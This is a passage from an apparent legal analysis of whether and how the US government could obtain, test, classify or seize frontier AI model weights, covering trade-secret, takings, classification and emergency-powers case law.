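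The comparison between source code and model weights is weakest on theft. Someone who stole Toyota's throttle code would still need a compatible engine computer and a car to use it. Stolen trading code can reveal a profitable strategy, but a thief needs market data, fast connections and money to exploit it, and the strategy may stop working once others adopt it. Stolen weights, by contrast, are a working product that a thief can run on rented chips, and the harm extends beyond the developer to anyone the thief uses them to attack. Giancarlo and Duffy's arguments against keeping code on government computers therefore apply more strongly to weights.

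Their preferred remedy, inspection on the owner's premises, also works better for weights than for source code. A skilled programmer who reads a trading algorithm can remember the idea behind it, even if she has no phone to copy it with. Testers can't memorise two terabytes of numbers, though they may still remember the model's architecture or a way around its safeguards.

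## Can a developer refuse on trade secret or takings grounds?

A developer can rarely defeat a lawful demand for access by showing that its weights are secret. Courts usually protect secret material by limiting who may see it and what they may do with it. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, so an owner can usually claim money but can't stop the agency. A developer's takings claim would be weak if officials only tested the model confidentially, and much stronger if they let a rival use the weights or used the model for their own work without paying.

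### Why secrecy is not a defence by itself

Weights fit the usual definition of a trade secret as long as the developer guards them, since part of their value comes from rivals not having them. But the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets. The owner can only ask a judge to weigh the harm of disclosure against the need for it.

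In an ordinary lawsuit, the owner must first show that the material is a trade secret and that disclosure could cause harm. The other side must then show that the material is relevant and necessary to its case. If it does, the judge normally orders disclosure under a protective order, which might limit access to named experts, forbid copying and require the experts to return everything at the end. In *du Pont v. Masland* (1917), a former employee wanted to reveal a company's manufacturing processes to his expert witnesses. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes let the trial judge decide whether the secrets could be revealed, to whom and with what precautions.

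Judges have less freedom to impose such terms on an agency. In *FCC v. Schreiber* (1965), a district judge ordered a television company to give the FCC information, but only in confidence. The Supreme Court struck out that condition because Congress had left such procedures to the FCC. A developer should therefore negotiate confidentiality with the agency first. In court, it would do better to argue that a demand for a copy of the weights is unreasonable when hosted testing would meet the agency's need.

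A developer usually cannot sue the agency for misusing its secrets either. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue people who steal or misuse trade secrets, but it exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by a government body. The exemption gives an agency no new power, since the activity must already be lawful on some other ground. It does not mention contractors, so a developer could still sue a company that tested a model for the government and then copied the weights for its own product.

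### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case on trade secrets held by the government is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to give the EPA before it could sell its pesticides. Congress later let the EPA publish much of this data and rely on it when another company applied to register a similar product. Monsanto sued, arguing that both practices took its property.

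The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, because Missouri law treated them as property and owners can sell them or put them in a trust. The EPA argued that federal pesticide law had displaced any state property right, but the Court replied that the Takings Clause would then have no force. By the same reasoning, Congress could not avoid paying for weights by declaring that no one owns them.

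Whether the EPA had taken the property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

| Data submitted | What the law provided at the time | Was there a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law did not address how the government could use or publish the test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | If Monsanto and the EPA agreed that data were trade secrets, the EPA could not publish them or use them for a rival without consent | Yes, if the EPA broke this promise and Monsanto was not adequately compensated |
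| After 30 September 1978 | Monsanto had ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

The promise in the 1972 law decided the case. Monsanto had handed over data on the understanding that the EPA would keep them secret, and Congress could not release the EPA from that promise without compensation. After 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms and submitted its data anyway to sell its products.

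For the years before 1972, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for officials to disclose secrets without authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, especially in an industry that had long been regulated. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, seeing no reason why a general law with criminal penalties should create a weaker expectation of confidentiality than a clause in the pesticide law.

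A developer should therefore get an explicit promise before it hands over weights. Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality but creates no enforceable rights, so it is a poor substitute for the 1972 law. A signed agreement to delete the weights would be better, and the developer could sue for breach of contract if the agency kept them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no confidentiality clause, so it would leave developers close to Monsanto's position before 1972. They could still argue that frontier AI has no long history of regulation.

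The Court also limited which losses can support a takings claim. A trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so Monsanto would have no claim for sales lost because published data showed that a pesticide was harmful. By the same reasoning, a developer could not claim a taking if customers left because a government test revealed a dangerous ability.

### Tobacco, raisins and strawberries

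When the government physically takes property, it must pay the owner, however small the loss. When it restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually apply the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, and the Supreme Court found no taking. Under this test, a judge considers the economic impact on the owner, the character of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, the factor that decided Monsanto's case.

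The federal appeals court in Boston applied these factors to ingredient lists in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002). A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by relative amount, and let the state publish the lists whenever this "could reduce risks to public health". The court blocked the law, though each of its three judges gave different reasons, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004). According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the ruling, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the companies would suffer enormous losses for speculative gains to health. Massachusetts also gave them no substantial benefit in return.

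The ruling would help a developer fight a law that let officials publish its weights. It would help much less against a confidential test, because publication was what threatened to destroy the tobacco companies' secrets.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal program to support raisin prices. The government ordered growers to set aside part of their crop for it without charge, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and just over $200,000 for disobeying the order. The Supreme Court held that the order was a physical taking, because the Constitution protects movable goods as fully as land. The Court noted that it had long ago said the government must also pay to use patents.

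The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held, six to three, that this was a physical taking because the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people out. The limited hours affected only how much the state might owe in compensation.

The Court made three exceptions. An isolated trespass is not a taking, and neither is entry that property law has traditionally allowed. The government may also require access as a condition of a benefit, such as a permit, licence or registration, according to the Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. Most health and safety inspections fall under this last exception. But, as in *Koontz*, the condition must have an "essential nexus" with the regulation's purpose and be roughly proportionate to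 it, according to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*.

The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) suggests that the Court may have meant to treat private parties with a role in regulation differently from public officials. If so, developers would have a better takings argument against the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers than against CAISI's staff. However, the verifiers would be checking for dangers to the public, whereas the Court thought the union organisers' visits were unrelated to any such danger.

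None of these cases settles whether copying a file is a physical taking. The Hornes would have lost their raisins, but a developer can still use and sell its model after an agency copies the weights. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Horne*, noted that even the majority did not call *Monsanto* a physical takings case, although the company had presumably handed over its data in some physical form.

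The Texas Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Jim Olive Photography v. University of Houston System* (2021), after a public university put a photographer's picture on its website without permission. The court held that this was not automatically a taking, since he could still use and license the picture. The U.S. Supreme Court later told the Texas court to reconsider the case in light of *Cedar Point*. A federal judge would probably apply the *Penn Central* factors to a copy of the weights, but the developer would have a serious argument that the copying is automatically a taking.

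### Four things an agency might do with the weights

If a new statute requires a developer to give CAISI a copy of an unreleased model's weights, whether the government owes the developer compensation will depend mainly on what it does with the copy.

If CAISI tests the model in confidence for 30 days and then deletes its copy, there is probably no taking. The economic impact is close to zero because no competitor gains anything, and the purpose is public safety. The developer's expectations would be stronger if it had trained the model before Congress passed the law. The developer could also argue that CAISI physically took a copy, and that this is a taking under *Cedar Point* however briefly CAISI kept it. But a court that accepted this argument might still award nothing. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the government owes no compensation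 when the owner loses no money from a taking.

Hosted testing is safer still for the government, because the developer keeps the only copy of the weights and the visit resembles an inspection. If an agency subpoenaed the weights instead, it could cite *Hurtado v. United States* (1973), in which the Court held that the government does not have to pay people for performing their public duty to give evidence.

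Indefinite retention gives the developer a better case, though probably not a winning one at first. A permanent copy looks more like the raisins taken in *Horne* than a month-long test does, and it exposes the developer to theft for as long as the model is valuable. But the developer keeps its advantage over competitors unless the copy leaks. The claim would be strong if the law had promised deletion and Congress later let CAISI keep the copy, since that would repeat what happened to the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978.

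If the agency kept the weights as evidence, the developer would have a harder time winning compensation. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors held a wholesaler's drugs as evidence until the drugs expired. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings claims against the federal government, refused compensation even though no one had accused the wholesaler of a crime.

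Sharing the weights with another agency for more tests would probably not be a taking either, particularly if the statute already allowed this when the developer handed them over. The 1978 pesticide law gave Monsanto notice that the EPA could reveal its formulas to other federal agencies it consulted. Justice O'Connor treated use inside the government as less harmful than publication because it did not affect Monsanto's position in foreign markets.

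A contractor bound to secrecy could also test the model without causing much loss. But if the contractor builds its own models and the government lets it learn from the weights, the developer has a strong claim. Under *Monsanto*, an owner loses its property in a secret once others are allowed to use it, even if the owner can still use it. The developer could not stop the arrangement by objecting that it mainly benefits a rival, because the Court accepted promoting competition as a public use.

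The developer's case for a physical taking is strongest if the government uses the model for its own work, such as writing software or defending its networks. The Court in *Horne* described the direct appropriation of property for the government's own use as the classic taking. A government lawyer would answer that the agency isn't a competitor, so the developer keeps its advantage over other companies. But the government would be getting for free a service it would otherwise have to buy. Even under the *Penn Central* factors, the developer's lost revenue and the fact that this use is unrelated to testing would favour the developer.

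### Is permission to release a model a benefit?

A statute could avoid many of these claims by making access a condition of release, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would. The government would rely on *Monsanto*, in which the Court found no taking when a company knowingly submitted its data in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. The condition only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

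A developer would reply that selling its own product is not a favour from the government. The Court agreed in *Horne*, rejecting the government's argument that growers who disliked the program could sell their grapes for wine. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished the pesticide case, the New York Times reported: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." *Philip Morris* also supports the developer's argument, because Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies disclose their secrets as a condition of selling tobacco, even though it is dangerous.

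A model that could help an amateur break into a power grid is dangerous, which makes it more like the pesticides in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto than the raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. If Congress required a licence for models with such abilities, courts would probably let it make confidential testing a condition. A requirement that covered every large model, regardless of its abilities, would be easier to challenge. A demand for a permanent copy or free use of the model would also be easier to challenge, because the government needs neither to decide whether the model is safe to release.

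If courts extend the *Koontz* test from land to AI licences, Congress could not avoid it by writing the condition into a statute. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the test covers conditions set by legislatures as well as by officials in individual cases.

A developer that has not asked to release a model has not asked for a benefit, so the government has nothing to exchange for access to it. This applies both to early checkpoints and to models the developer intends to use only inside the company. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto could forgo American registration and sell a pesticide only abroad if it valued its secrets more than American sales. A developer could likewise keep a model in-house and refuse the test.

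Congress could close this gap by requiring a licence to train very large models or use them internally, with access as one of its terms. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a company has to develop a model and when it begins. Their advice concerns due process, but it would help here too, because developers would know the terms before spending money on training. Without such a licence, the government could still claim a power to inspect unreleased models for safety, but it could not describe the access as part of a bargain.

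### Usually money, not a court order

A developer that proves a taking usually cannot block it. The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for compensation, and claims above $10,000 generally go to the Court of Federal Claims. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have stopped the EPA from using the data, because the company could sue for money afterwards. The Constitution does not require the government to pay first. Compensation does little for a developer that fears a leak, since it may have to hand over the weights and wait years for a judgment.

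The tobacco companies won an order blocking the law, but they were suing a state, and the Tucker Act covers only claims against the United States. Their victory is therefore weak support for a similar order against a federal agency.

The Hornes refused to hand over the raisins and argued that the fine was unconstitutional, and the Court let them raise that defence without paying the fine first. A developer facing a daily fine under a testing statute could try the same defence. But the Court called the Hornes' situation unusual, and a developer that lost could owe a large sum in accumulated fines.

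A developer that wants to keep its weights should first argue that the agency has no legal authority to demand them. A district court can block an unauthorised demand, whereas a takings claim generally assumes that the government acted lawfully and owes money. The developer has six years to file a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court cannot hear the claim while the developer has another suit pending against the government over the same facts, so the developer must plan the order of its lawsuits.

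Owners of patents and copyrights have a simpler claim under 28 U.S.C. 1498. If the government uses a patented invention or infringes a copyright without permission, the owner can sue for compensation without proving a taking. The statute does not cover trade secrets, although Congress has added other rights to it over the years.

The section might still let a developer seek payment for parts of a model, such as copyrighted code or a patented method of running it. The developer would struggle to claim copyright in the weights, because a training process sets them and American copyright requires a human author. It would need a takings claim, a contract or some other basis to sue over the weights.

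### What is a copy worth when the developer keeps the original?

Compensation is normally the market value of the property when the government takes it. Courts measure what the owner has lost, and a developer that still has its weights has not lost the whole model. Training cost is a poor measure of compensation because a model may be worth much more or much less than it cost to train.

Suppose exclusive control of an unreleased model is worth $10 billion. If CAISI tests a copy and deletes it, the developer loses almost nothing. If the government instead gives the weights to a rival and the value of the developer's rights falls to $6 billion, the developer loses $4 billion, even though its own copy works as well as before.

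If an agency uses the model for its own work, a court could instead award a reasonable licence fee. If 20,000 employees used it for a year and similar customers paid $30 per user per month, the starting figure would be $7.2 million. If the agency ran the model on its own chips, the court should deduct the cost of the computing power included in an ordinary subscription. It might add something if the developer lost other customers because of the agency's use. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the loss of the laundry's customer routes as well as the use of its plant.

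Finding a market price would be the hardest part. Developers seldom sell copies of frontier weights, and an unreleased model has no customers. A court could look at what cloud companies pay to host similar models, what investors pay for shares in the developer, or what customers pay for the previous version. These figures would be rough, and the developer would have to persuade the judge that its expected profits were not speculative.

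The government might also claim that its testing made the model more valuable by finding flaws before release. In *Horne*, it argued that the raisin program had raised the price of the growers' remaining crop. Justice Stephen Breyer wanted the lower court to consider deducting that gain from the growers' compensation, but the majority refused to count the general benefits of regulation as payment for a specific taking.

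## Could the government classify a private model, and would that give it access?

The government probably cannot classify a model that a company trained with its own money and data, unless the model contains secret information about nuclear weapons. Even if it could, classification would not give the government a copy, because classifying information only restricts who may see it. To obtain the information, an agency needs a separate power, such as a subpoena, a contract or a search warrant. Secrecy still matters to developers, because officials can withhold the test questions, the scores and the threshold from the company whose model they test.

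### What the president's order covers

Officials classify most American secrets under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. An official with written authority may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to harm national security in a way the official can describe. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, including scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could easily cover a frontier model.

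The harder condition to meet is that the government must own the information, produce it or have it produced, or control it. A company that pays for the training and keeps the weights on its own servers has not made them for the government. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and this definition still stands. No agency originated a private company's weights, so the definition counts against any argument that officials control them because they can restrict exports.

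Rules written under an earlier order explicitly barred officials from classifying a product of private research that revealed no secrets given to its developer, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order omits that language, but its definition of "information" has much the same effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* likewise describes the system's aim as protecting "government-held information".

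The order also lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something sensitive. A model trained on public text might count as such a collection, but officials could classify it only if it also had the required connection to the government.

### When government money or data changes the answer

| How the developer made the model | Could officials classify it under the order? |
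|---|---|
| With its own money and data | Almost certainly not |
| The same, but agencies later bought subscriptions | Not the model, though agencies' prompts and the replies could be secret |
| Partly with a federal research grant | Possibly, if the terms show that the developer produced it for the government |
| Under a classified contract, as a special version for an agency | Yes, but only that version |
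| By training it on secret government data | Probably, even if the company paid for the training |

Under a 1985 presidential directive, classification is the way to control federally funded basic research when national security requires it, so officials could argue for classifying a model developed with a federal grant. However, they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security.

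When a model is trained on secret data, the relevant rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification*, which applies to companies that do classified work. Officials can classify information that such a company creates outside a classified contract only if it meets two conditions. The information must incorporate secrets the government had already given the company, and the government must at least partly own or control the information, or have had it produced. A model trained on intelligence reports would meet the first condition. On the second, the government would point out that it owns the reports, and the developer would reply that the government does not own the weights. If the model could recite passages from the reports, the government would probably win. Engineers have no reliable way to remove the secret part from a weights file, so officials would probably treat the whole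 file as secret.

A developer could accidentally incorporate classified information into its model's weights. This would happen if NSA testers showed a cleared employee secret questions that the model answered too well, and the company used those questions as examples to train the model to refuse them. The company would do better to ask for an unclassified description of the weakness and write its own examples.

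An agency that commissions a special version of a model can get the weights by listing them in the contract as a deliverable. Classifying the weights does not require the company to hand them over. When a classified contract ends, the company must deliver anything it still owes and return whatever the government supplied, though it may keep copies of the government's material for two years unless told otherwise.

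Another provision of the same rule comes closest to giving officials access. If a company that does classified work thinks its own independent research should be classified, it must protect the research and submit it to an interested agency, which decides whether to classify it. But this depends on the company's judgement, and the company could probably submit a written description of a model instead of the weights.

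### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, can make private work secret. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist, 2002) describes it as the only American statute that sets up a program to restrict the spread of information. The Act covers "Restricted Data", which means all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing materials such as plutonium, or using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Such data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret".

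Under the Energy Department's regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), only the energy secretary or deputy secretary may classify information generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and publish a notice, which can leave out the details. Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, identifies three private technologies that the government classified at least in part: the SILEX uranium enrichment process, another laser method of separating isotopes, and laser fusion work by the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. All three were nuclear technologies, so they are limited precedents for a general-purpose model.

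In the best-known court case, the government sued in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented certain concepts together for the first time. Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, doubted that the article would let someone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He issued a preliminary injunction blocking publication.

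About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so other judges do not have to follow Warren's reasoning.

### If a model can describe a bomb

A language model can combine public facts much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that its answer could be Restricted Data even if every source was public. They suggest that the weights may be Restricted Data too if the public can extract the information from them, as with an open model. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers are Restricted Data.

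This distinction would help the developer of an unreleased model, but it fits poorly with the Act, under which a bomb design is Restricted Data even if its author keeps it in a locked safe. Fine-tuning can also recover knowledge that safeguards have only suppressed, so the government could argue that a filter does not change what the weights contain. A better argument for the developer is that the weights contain only numbers from which a computer might produce a design, not the design itself. No court has ruled on this question.

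Communicating Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer that a developer had reason to believe this from its published warnings about nuclear risks. Unfortunately, that would make a company that disclosed a danger easier to prosecute than one that kept quiet.

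The Act does not require a developer to hand over a model merely because it may contain nuclear secrets. But it lets the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission subpoena testimony and documents to help enforce it, and Zhang and Henderson say the agencies could use this power to evaluate a model's outputs. This may be the best existing legal basis for examining an unreleased model, because the Act covers information from the moment the information is created, while most other agencies would have to connect their demand to something the developer had sold, exported or claimed.

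The power is still narrow. A developer could object that weights are not documents and could refuse questions about hacking or biology. Testers can learn what a model reveals about bombs by prompting it on the developer's machines, so the agencies would struggle to justify demanding a copy.

So far such testing has depended on cooperation. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic began working with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency in April 2024 to test Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Developers need the government's help with such tests because they may not know which nuclear facts are still secret.

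### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions described in patent applications. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year at a time, and the agency can ask for renewals. An applicant who deliberately discloses the invention can go to prison for up to two years.

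The Act expressly lets the applicant claim compensation for harm caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. If the government classified a model under another law, the developer might have to bring a takings claim instead.

The Act applies to weights only if a developer seeks a patent that describes them, and developers have little reason to do so. A developer can patent a training method without filing the trained model, and a patent would normally require it to publish what it wants to keep secret. Even if the patent office issues a secrecy order, the government receives only the application, which would not let it run the model.

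### What secret testing does to a developer

Because the NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, secrecy can affect a company even when its model is unclassified. Under Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The NSA could therefore tell a developer that its model had crossed the threshold without saying which tasks it had completed, how it had scored or where the threshold was. The developer could not then reproduce the result or work out how much to change the model.

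To receive the details, an employee would need a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a work-related need to know. The company would need approval to handle secrets, which includes a review of foreign ownership and influence, and would have to keep those secrets in approved rooms and on approved computers. Clearances generally go to US citizens, but frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so an employee who learned of a weakness might be unable to explain it to the engineer best placed to fix it.

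NASA has also reserved the right to withhold its reasons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary information* (2011) covered companies that sent NASA research proposals. NASA might reject a proposal but think the idea would deserve classification if the government had jurisdiction over it. The agency was then to tell the company why it should protect the idea, unless the explanation was itself too sensitive. NASA could not classify the idea in such a case.

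People who are allowed to see classified information can challenge its classification. A contractor that gets no answer from the agency within 120 days can appeal to an interagency panel. But an uncleared developer cannot use this process, and the panel would decide only whether the test details should be secret, not whether the NSA had scored the model correctly.

A court might offer a little more if a future law attached penalties to the designation. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its interests in several American wind farms. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond, but not to see the classified evidence. In a dispute over the NSA's benchmark, nearly all the evidence might be classified.

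Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. CAISI staff without clearance could not check the results either. Officials could reduce the problem by writing a separate unclassified report for the developer. Executive Order 13526 directs them, where practicable, to put classified material in an addendum when it makes up only a small part of a document.

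### A new law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act

Mark and Scher examine a broader power that would let agencies classify AI research anywhere, including in universities. Anyone who published classified research would face penalties like those for disclosing other secrets. Mark and Scher offer this as an example of a policy that could survive in court and do not argue for making it a priority. No existing law gives agencies this power, and under the major questions doctrine Congress would have to grant it clearly. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from some rulemaking procedures, since approval to collect new information from companies can take 208 days.

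Their historical case for secrecy begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who reportedly led efforts to keep atomic research from Nazi Germany. In 1940 American scientists withheld measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the wrong result from their own measurements and turned to heavy water, but could not get enough of it.

The main constitutional objection is that a ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has presumed such orders invalid since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the documents. Mark and Scher adopt the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which allows a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".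 They note that the restraint would come from enforcing a secrecy label against a publisher, not from the label itself.

In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the known power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher knew of no comparable demonstration for AI when they wrote in 2025. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are better evidence that models can cause harm, but they do not show that publishing a particular training method would cause a disaster. A law aimed at weights would probably be easier to defend in court than one aimed at research papers, because courts are less likely to treat weights as speech.

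Secrecy may also work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. A country that learns how to build a nuclear weapon still needs uranium or plutonium, while someone who learns a better training method may need only chips that are already on the market. Mark and Scher accept that the internet has already made research secrecy harder to enforce, and they expect AI to make it harder still because people can both share the research and begin developing AI on personal computers.

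The proposal would restrict research findings and use separate licences to control the release of models. If Congress wanted officials to examine models, it would have to require developers to submit them for testing. Otherwise a developer could keep its training methods secret, as the law required, and never show the government its weights.

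## Could the president seize or take control of a model in an emergency?

Even in an emergency, the president needs a statute, or a constitutional power that Congress has not restricted, to take a company's property. No existing statute clearly lets him take an American developer's weights. Emergency laws are more useful for stopping a model than for obtaining a copy, especially when foreigners are involved. Two laws let him take over the plant of a company that refuses certain military orders, but it is debatable whether weights are the kind of goods those laws cover.

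### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

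The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Less than eight weeks after the seizure, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

Two statutes of the time let a president take property, but the government admitted that Truman had not met their conditions. It complained that the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". When Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley labour law in 1947, it rejected an amendment that would have created a broader power to settle strikes through emergency seizures. Under that law Truman could have ordered the strikers back to work for 80 days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown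 Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, but he chose not to.

The government also relied on the president's command of the armed forces. Black replied that taking property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

The Court also did not make the companies wait and sue for compensation, because it doubted that they could recover money for an unlawful seizure and thought the damage would be hard to measure. An AI developer could likewise ask a judge to stop an unauthorised seizure instead of claiming payment afterwards.

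According to the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and one other justice insisted that every seizure needs specific authority. The others left more room for emergencies. Courts now mostly follow the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions into three categories:

- **With Congress's authority.** The president acts under a statute that expressly or implicitly allows what he does. His power is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges him has a heavy burden.
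- **With Congress silent.** The president has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome depends more on events than on legal theory, and inaction by Congress may in practice invite him to act.
- **Against Congress's will.** The president does something incompatible with what Congress has said or implied. His power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

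Jackson considered the steel seizure to be against Congress's will because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could seize private property, and Truman had used none of them.

### When Congress's silence counts as consent

The Court allowed the president more power in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). In 1979, President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian assets after militants took Americans hostage in Tehran. To free the hostages, he agreed to cancel the court orders that American creditors had won against those assets, transfer the assets, and send the creditors' claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed about $3.4 million for work in Iran, sued.

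The Court held that a statute authorised Carter to cancel the orders and transfer the assets. It found no statute that authorised suspending the claims, but upheld the suspension because presidents had settled claims against foreign governments for well over a century and Congress had repeatedly passed laws that accepted the practice.

A president who took a developer's weights would have no such history to cite. He might point out that Congress did not stop the Commerce Department's June 2026 letters to Anthropic, but they only restricted who could use its models. The Court also described *Dames & Moore* as exceedingly narrow in its 2026 tariff decision.

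### IEEPA: blocking, compelling and confiscating

Carter used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which applies once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. Its main section, *Presidential authorities* in the U.S. Code, then lets the president "direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". These dealings include holding, use and transfer.

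These words easily cover an order to stop supplying a model to a foreign customer. An order about weights that an American company keeps private is harder to justify, because the government would have to identify a foreign interest in them. Large developers have foreign investors, but shareholders do not normally have a legal interest in a company's assets. The government could cite *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago let it freeze an American charity's assets, reasoning that a foreign interest need not amount to legal title. But if foreign shareholders were enough, the president could control the property of almost any large American company, and a court would probably hesitate to read the law that broadly.

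IEEPA's best wording for a president who wants a copy of the weights is the power to "direct and compel" any "transfer" of property. The Supreme Court upheld a transfer under those words in *Dames & Moore*, but the assets belonged to Iran. In 2001 Congress added a separate power to confiscate property when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, but only from foreigners who planned or helped the hostilities or attack. President George W. Bush used this power in 2003 to confiscate Iraqi government funds in American banks. Congress would hardly have needed to add such a limited power if IEEPA already let the president permanently take anyone's property. The better reading is that the president can block an American developer's dealings with foreigners but cannot permanently take its weights.

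A developer could also rely on IEEPA's exception for informational materials. The president may not use the law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia cited this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

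Weights are information in the everyday sense, but the government would argue that they are a working tool, more like industrial software than a film. It would also argue that the exception does not cover exports controlled under certain older provisions of export law. Congress repealed those provisions in 2018 without updating the cross-reference, so it is unclear how much that limit still covers. The exception would not help a developer against an order confined to the United States, though the government would have the most difficulty showing a foreign interest for such an order.

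The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes a broad reading of IEEPA riskier. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the law's power to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate importation did not include the power to tax. The statute lists nine things the president can do but does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose them in about half a century.

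A demand for weights would have firmer support in IEEPA's text, which mentions "transfer" and "use". But no president is known to have used the statute to take a working product from an American company, and the Court treated a similar lack of precedent as strong evidence against the tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also said that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought the case could be decided without the doctrine, so lower courts do not have to follow that part.

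### Section 706: cables and radio stations

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president separate powers over radio and wire communication. According to Reason, the conditions for using the radio power include a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". Under the U.S. Code's *War Powers of President*, the president can then close radio stations and certain devices that serve as navigational aids, or let a government department use or control them. The U.S. Department of Justice has interpreted an earlier version of the law as letting the president take over stations, or merely stop messages that would harm national security.

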